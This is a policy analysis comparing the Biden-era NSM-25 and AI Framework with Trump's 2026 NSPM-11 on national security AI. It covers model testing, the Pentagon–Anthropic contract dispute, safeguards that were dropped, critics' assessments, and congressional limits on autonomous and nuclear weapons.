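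The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, criticised the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. In the federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argued that nobody outside the process could catch its errors. She proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. An extra assessor would take time and money, but these centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts.

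The criticism slightly overstates the NSA's control, because the order has three agencies create the test. But all three belong to the executive branch, and the NSA's director makes the main decision. Critics of NSM-25 had objected similarly to agencies judging their own systems, although here the government is judging private companies' models.

The public knows little about how the system works. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework but did not release the document, its measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the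 government that month. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Tests of offensive cyber skills have to be partly secret because the questions could help an attacker. NSM-25 publicly set out the division of work and the main risks to be tested. It did not require AISI to publish its results, but AISI chose to publish some of its evaluations.

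The White House took closer control of CAISSI. In about April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre, Reuters reported, citing The Information. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had been asked to report to a White House office informally.

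Critics feared that political officials might alter or suppress findings that the AI industry disliked. Others thought the centre might gain influence and money from being closer to the president. NSM-25 had already required AISI to send its results to the president through the National Security Adviser. Supervision of the staff was a bigger change, because it could affect which tests they ran and how they wrote up the results.

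### The other institutions

Of the bodies to which NSM-25 gave work, the NSA's AI Security Center has most clearly survived. NSM-25 required the NSA to develop classified cyber tests through the center, which already existed. Trump's NSPM-11 gives the center a different task, forming partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced AI from threats that include "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a rival model on the outputs of another company's model.

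The Energy Department's work on nuclear risks also began before NSM-25. Anthropic had been working with the department's National Nuclear Security Administration since 2024. In August 2025 the company announced that it and the agency had built a classifier to detect potentially dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. The announcement shows that cooperation continued under Trump, but it does not show whether the department carried out the tests NSM-25 had ordered or sent the president its first annual assessment.

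NSPM-11 directs the Energy Department to develop uses of AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for applying AI to scientific research. Neither the memorandum's published text nor Executive Order 14409 requires the department to test models for nuclear risks, though it can still do so under its own authority. Trump also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, due by 3 September 2026, which could contain instructions on such testing.

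Chief AI Officers and AI Governance Boards had more than one legal basis. NSM-25 and the AI Framework required them at agencies that used AI in national security systems, but the budget office's M-24-10 had already required them at many of the same departments. Its Trump-era replacement, M-25-21, kept both the officers and the boards, so a department such as Energy still had to have them after the rescission. The officers lost the powers that the AI Framework had given them, including the power to grant risk-practice waivers. Agencies outside the budget office's requirements no longer had to have an officer or a board.

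The AI National Security Coordination Group had no basis other than NSM-25, which created it to harmonise how agencies bought, approved and tested AI. The memorandum made the Chief AI Officers of the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence its co-chairs. NSPM-11 neither names the group nor creates a direct successor, so the group's mandate ended on 5 June 2026. Agencies may still cooperate on buying, approving and testing AI, since NSPM-11 orders them to share data and models.

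The older Committee on National Security Systems gained a larger role in AI policy. It dates from 1990, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and rests on a directive that Trump left in place. Under NSM-25, it mainly supplied security rules for other agencies, and its members could send their Chief AI Officers to the Coordination Group. In NSPM-11, Trump gave it the much more important task of working with the budget office to write the new rules for AI in national security systems.

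The National Security Council's technology directorate, which had led the drafting of NSM-25, had the least protection because its position depended on how a president organised his staff. On his first day, Trump issued a new directive on the council's organisation. In NSPM-11, the White House gave the leading policy roles to the president's science and technology adviser and the budget office. The National Security Adviser, who was to receive most of the reports under NSM-25, mainly reviews drafts and receives notices of exceptions to contracting rules.

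## How the 2026 memorandum replaced it

In February 2026, four months before Trump signed NSPM-11, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance inside the United States, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. A legal battle followed. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, both saw this dispute as a reason for the new memorandum's rules on contracts.

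NSM-25 was still in force during the dispute but did not settle it. The AI Framework left autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and did not mention mass surveillance. Anthropic was using a contract to set limits that the government had not set for itself. Those limits mattered only for uses the Pentagon considered lawful.

Trump responded by giving agencies two orders. They must ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in the memorandum's second section. This applies to subcontractors too, so a company cannot avoid the rule by selling through a larger contractor.

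Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, saw two questions in the dispute: who controls a system once it is in use, and what the government may lawfully do with it. The rule against disabling systems gives that control to the government. On the second question, Trump ordered new weapons rules and prohibited "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Anthropic's limit also covered mass surveillance that the law permits, so the prohibition does not replace it. Nguyen concluded that nobody had yet settled whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should set the limits.

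Two of the memorandum's rules are also vague. The second section requires that agencies' AI not "embed ideological bias", but that phrase is not among the eleven terms the memorandum defines. The contract clause leaves unclear whether a limit on use that both sides signed counts as a power to "prevent use". Agencies will have to decide, and a cautious supplier may give up such limits rather than risk its contracts.

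### What Trump kept, changed and dropped

Trump cancelled the Biden policy in one sentence, which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The White House did not list the guidance, but it plainly includes the AI Framework, NSM-25's companion document. It is less clear whether it includes departments' own AI rules. Under another clause, agencies must update their policies after the new guidance appears, which suggests that departmental rules could stay in place until then.

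The rescission took effect immediately, but the policy to replace the AI Framework was due 90 days later. In the meantime, agencies had general principles from the White House but no list of banned uses and no required steps for risky ones.

| Subject | NSM-25 and the AI Framework | NSPM-11 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine specific prohibitions | Broad bans on censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance | Changed |
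| High-impact safeguards | Assessment, testing, training and monitoring for each use | General duty to test; a later policy to supply details | Dropped |
| Civilian model testing | AISI to lead voluntary tests | No mention of the Commerce Department or CAISI | Dropped |
| Foreign talent | Faster visas for AI experts | No immigration measures; federal hiring, training and a reserve of outside experts | Dropped |
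| International norms | Strategy to promote them, including for military AI | Strategy to share findings about foreign AI threats with allies | Dropped |
| Procurement | Faster buying, open to more companies | Faster buying from several vendors; termination clause | Kept, with new penalties |
| Computing | Faster permits for data centres and power | Plan for high-security government computing and a test range | Changed |
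| Protection of AI firms | Review of foreign threats and supply chains | Joint security work with willing companies | Kept |
| Human accountability | Named people responsible for high-impact decisions; a human in nuclear decisions | Commanders and agency heads responsible; no nuclear rule in the public text | Kept in part |

Both policies allow waivers of up to a year, but for different purposes. Under the earlier policy, a Chief AI Officer could exempt an agency from a safeguard, such as the independent evaluation of a watchlist model. Under NSPM-11, an agency head may keep working with a company whose conduct conflicts with Trump's policy. For example, if a vendor repeatedly altered a model without permission but an agency relied on that model to detect cyberattacks, the agency head could find the relationship necessary to national security and keep the contract for a limited time, with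 extra oversight.

The agency head must personally report each exception to the president's science and technology adviser and the National Security Adviser within 30 days. The AI Framework had allowed three days for reporting its waivers and required agencies to publish yearly totals. NSPM-11 requires no public count, so outsiders will not know how often agencies decide they still need a company they were supposed to drop.

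### The charges against NSM-25

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the new memorandum, NSPM-11, accused NSM-25 of burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and fostering "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". It did not name a specific mandate or vendor. NSPM-11 itself repeats the complaint about vendors but blames slow adoption on "undue bureaucracy", not ideology.

The first charge probably refers to the AI Framework's clauses on equity and bias. One clause banned using AI to "unlawfully disadvantage" people because of traits such as race or sex, which added little to existing law. Another went further by requiring checks for harmful bias in high-impact systems, since a system can lawfully be less accurate for one group than for another. An official who objected to these checks could fairly call them a mandate. But the checks also measured whether the system worked, since a model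 that often confuses members of one group will lead investigators to the wrong people.

None of these clauses required agencies to favour a group or models to express a political view. NSM-25 also listed wider use of AI among its three objectives and ordered agencies to speed up purchasing and hiring. The paperwork for high-impact uses may have slowed some projects, but that would support a complaint about bureaucracy more than one about ideology.

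The charge about vendors is weaker. NSM-25 directed its purchasing group to find ways for companies without experienced contracting teams to compete, and nothing in it told agencies to rely on one supplier. The group's recommendations were due in May 2025, and Trump's officials controlled purchasing for most of the time NSM-25 was in force. In May 2026, while NSM-25 was still in force, the Department of War announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the same fact sheet.

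Trump had reason to worry about dependence on a single supplier, since the Anthropic dispute showed how much trouble a disagreement with one could cause. NSM-25 had encouraged competition without requiring agencies to use several vendors, whereas NSPM-11 orders them to bring in the most advanced models from multiple companies. That difference does not make NSM-25 the cause of the problem.

### The judgments of 2026

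Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, found "more continuity than change" in the policies that affect national security agencies. He cited the accountability passage, which keeps commanders responsible for the use of AI in a chain of command that leads up to the president. This was consistent with Biden's policy, and experts from both parties had argued for it for years. Horowitz also considered the order to update Directive 3000.09 common sense, because officials had already expected an update, technology had advanced, and a clearer text would help the many outsiders who now read a document meant for internal use.

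His reservations were about the people who would carry out the policy. He doubted that others would trust this White House to respect limits on its power, and he asked how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. He thought good language about responsibility works only if the officials enforcing it respect institutional checks.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the same text as a "decisive shift" in priority from cautious governance to speed. That description makes NSM-25 sound more cautious than it was. The Pentagon had changed its priorities before Trump replaced the memorandum. In a January 2026 AI strategy quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

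The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) focused on what Trump had removed. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) acknowledged that NSPM-11 requires AI use to be consistent with constitutional rights and privacy law, but objected that it gave agencies little information on how to comply, whereas the AI Framework had given them concrete steps. EPIC also said that most of the new memorandum runs contrary to protecting rights, which is an overstatement because much of it deals with computing, training and security.

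EPIC also noticed that the accountability passage refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". Constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens in the United States. A president cannot remove those protections by leaving people out of a memorandum, but the wording could affect what officials check, especially in immigration work, where the AI Framework had barred AI from making final decisions.

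The watchlist model shows how Horowitz and EPIC can both be right. Under either memorandum, the agency's leaders answer for how they use the model and the agency must test it, which is the continuity Horowitz described. Before 5 June 2026, the agency also had to write down how the model might fail, look for bias and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team review it. NSPM-11 contains none of these steps, which is the loss EPIC described. Horowitz was comparing the memorandums' aims and lines of responsibility, while EPIC was comparing the instructions officials had to follow. The loss EPIC described matters more to a wrongly listed traveller, because leaders can correct a mistake only if someone finds it.

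Nguyen argued that the government had found another way to get trustworthy AI. The government depends on models it did not build and cannot replicate, so it has to use its power as a customer. Lucrative contracts and help with security give companies a reason to cooperate. The threat of contract termination discourages them from interfering with systems in use, and having several suppliers keeps any one from becoming indispensable. In return, the government can insist that models be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, four terms that NSPM-11 defines. Robustness, for example, means maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions.

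This gives agencies a practical way to enforce standards against companies. It does much less to restrain the agencies, which write the contracts and decide whether to enforce them. Nguyen described the new system as including independent evaluation, but the published text of NSPM-11 does not require it. He also contrasted the new testing with Biden's reliance on a civilian standards body. NSM-25 had called for both AISI testing, which looked for dangers to the public before a company released a model, and agencies' own tests, which show whether a product suits their missions.

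Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supported the memorandum on the day of its release. Its president, Brad Carson, called it "an important step", according to Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. He liked the attention to technical staff, secure computing, testing and new guidance on autonomous weapons, and thought it would help the country adopt AI while keeping its military use in line with American values. The group had earlier criticised the Pentagon for overlooking the importance of hiring AI experts, so the hiring measures responded to one of its concerns. Carson's statement did not address the loss of the AI Framework, and the group still wanted Congress to strengthen the AI provisions in the next defence bill.

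### The rules that were to follow

Much of NSPM-11's effect depended on documents that officials had yet to write. Four were due by 3 September 2026: a revised Directive 3000.09, a policy for AI in national security systems, a classified annex and a plan for computing resources. By 3 October, agencies had to revise their purchasing procedures, start exchanging data and models, begin setting up the reserve of outside experts and develop an AI curriculum for staff. A joint strategy on AI risk and standard testing methods were due for White House review on the same day, along with the security partnerships with companies.

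The policy for national security systems has the most bearing on whether the lost safeguards return. NSPM-11 requires the Committee on National Security Systems and the budget office to keep it consistent with the rules for ordinary agencies, such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". M-25-21 has its own high-impact category, for which it requires testing, impact assessments and monitoring, as well as human review and appeals for people harmed by AI-enabled decisions. Copying these requirements would restore several of the minimum practices and add a form of redress that the AI Framework had not given the public. But "to the extent appropriate" lets the drafters leave out whatever they consider unsuitable for secret work.

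Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Someone must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, but a person need not steer it or approve each shot. Senior officials normally review a weapon twice, before formal development and before its use in operations. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

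NSPM-11 orders an update that respects the chain of command and accounts for advances in AI, but does not require stricter or looser human control. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued for widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Some systems that never fire anything themselves would then come under review.

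There is no known public report of a finished revision, and the 2023 text appears to remain in force. It is not yet clear whether officials completed the other documents on time. The annex is secret, and NSPM-11 does not require publication of the policy for national security systems, so a lack of public information about either would be weak evidence that officials had not completed it.

### Safeguards in law

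Congress has written some oversight of military AI into the National Defense Authorization Act, its annual defence policy bill, so a presidential memorandum cannot remove it. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the 2026 act also requires an unclassified notice within 30 days of any waiver of the directive, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver is expected to last. Congress therefore receives direct reports on autonomous weapons, whereas NSM-25 did not provide for such reports on AI in general.

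Section 1533 of the 2026 act comes closest to the AI Framework's minimum practices. It requires the Pentagon to create a standard method for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. The method is not due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and Basumallik and colleagues warned that some of the most powerful systems might have fewer users. The section does not cover civilian agencies, such as the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, and does not ban any particular use.

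A May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require a revision of the autonomy rules to cover AI that recommends or "materially influences" decisions on force, including much of the targeting software that concerned CSIS. The draft would also create a system for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

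The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own draft on 10 June, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. It would require ways for operators to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and records of how the weapon selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted language that largely followed a Democratic bill. But the draft assigns much of the performance checking to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. It is also less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals.

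The published text of NSPM-11 contains no equivalent of Biden's rule that a human must remain in nuclear decisions. Congress had already declared in section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, but this statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition. The Senate committee's draft would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

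As a statute, such a ban would bind later presidents until Congress changed it. It would be narrower in one respect than Biden's rule, which also covered actions critical to a decision to end the use of nuclear weapons. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid in a separate bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the defence bill had passed the full House and the Senate committee by mid-October. On 22 October the Center for American Progress still urged lawmakers, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong limits in the final version.
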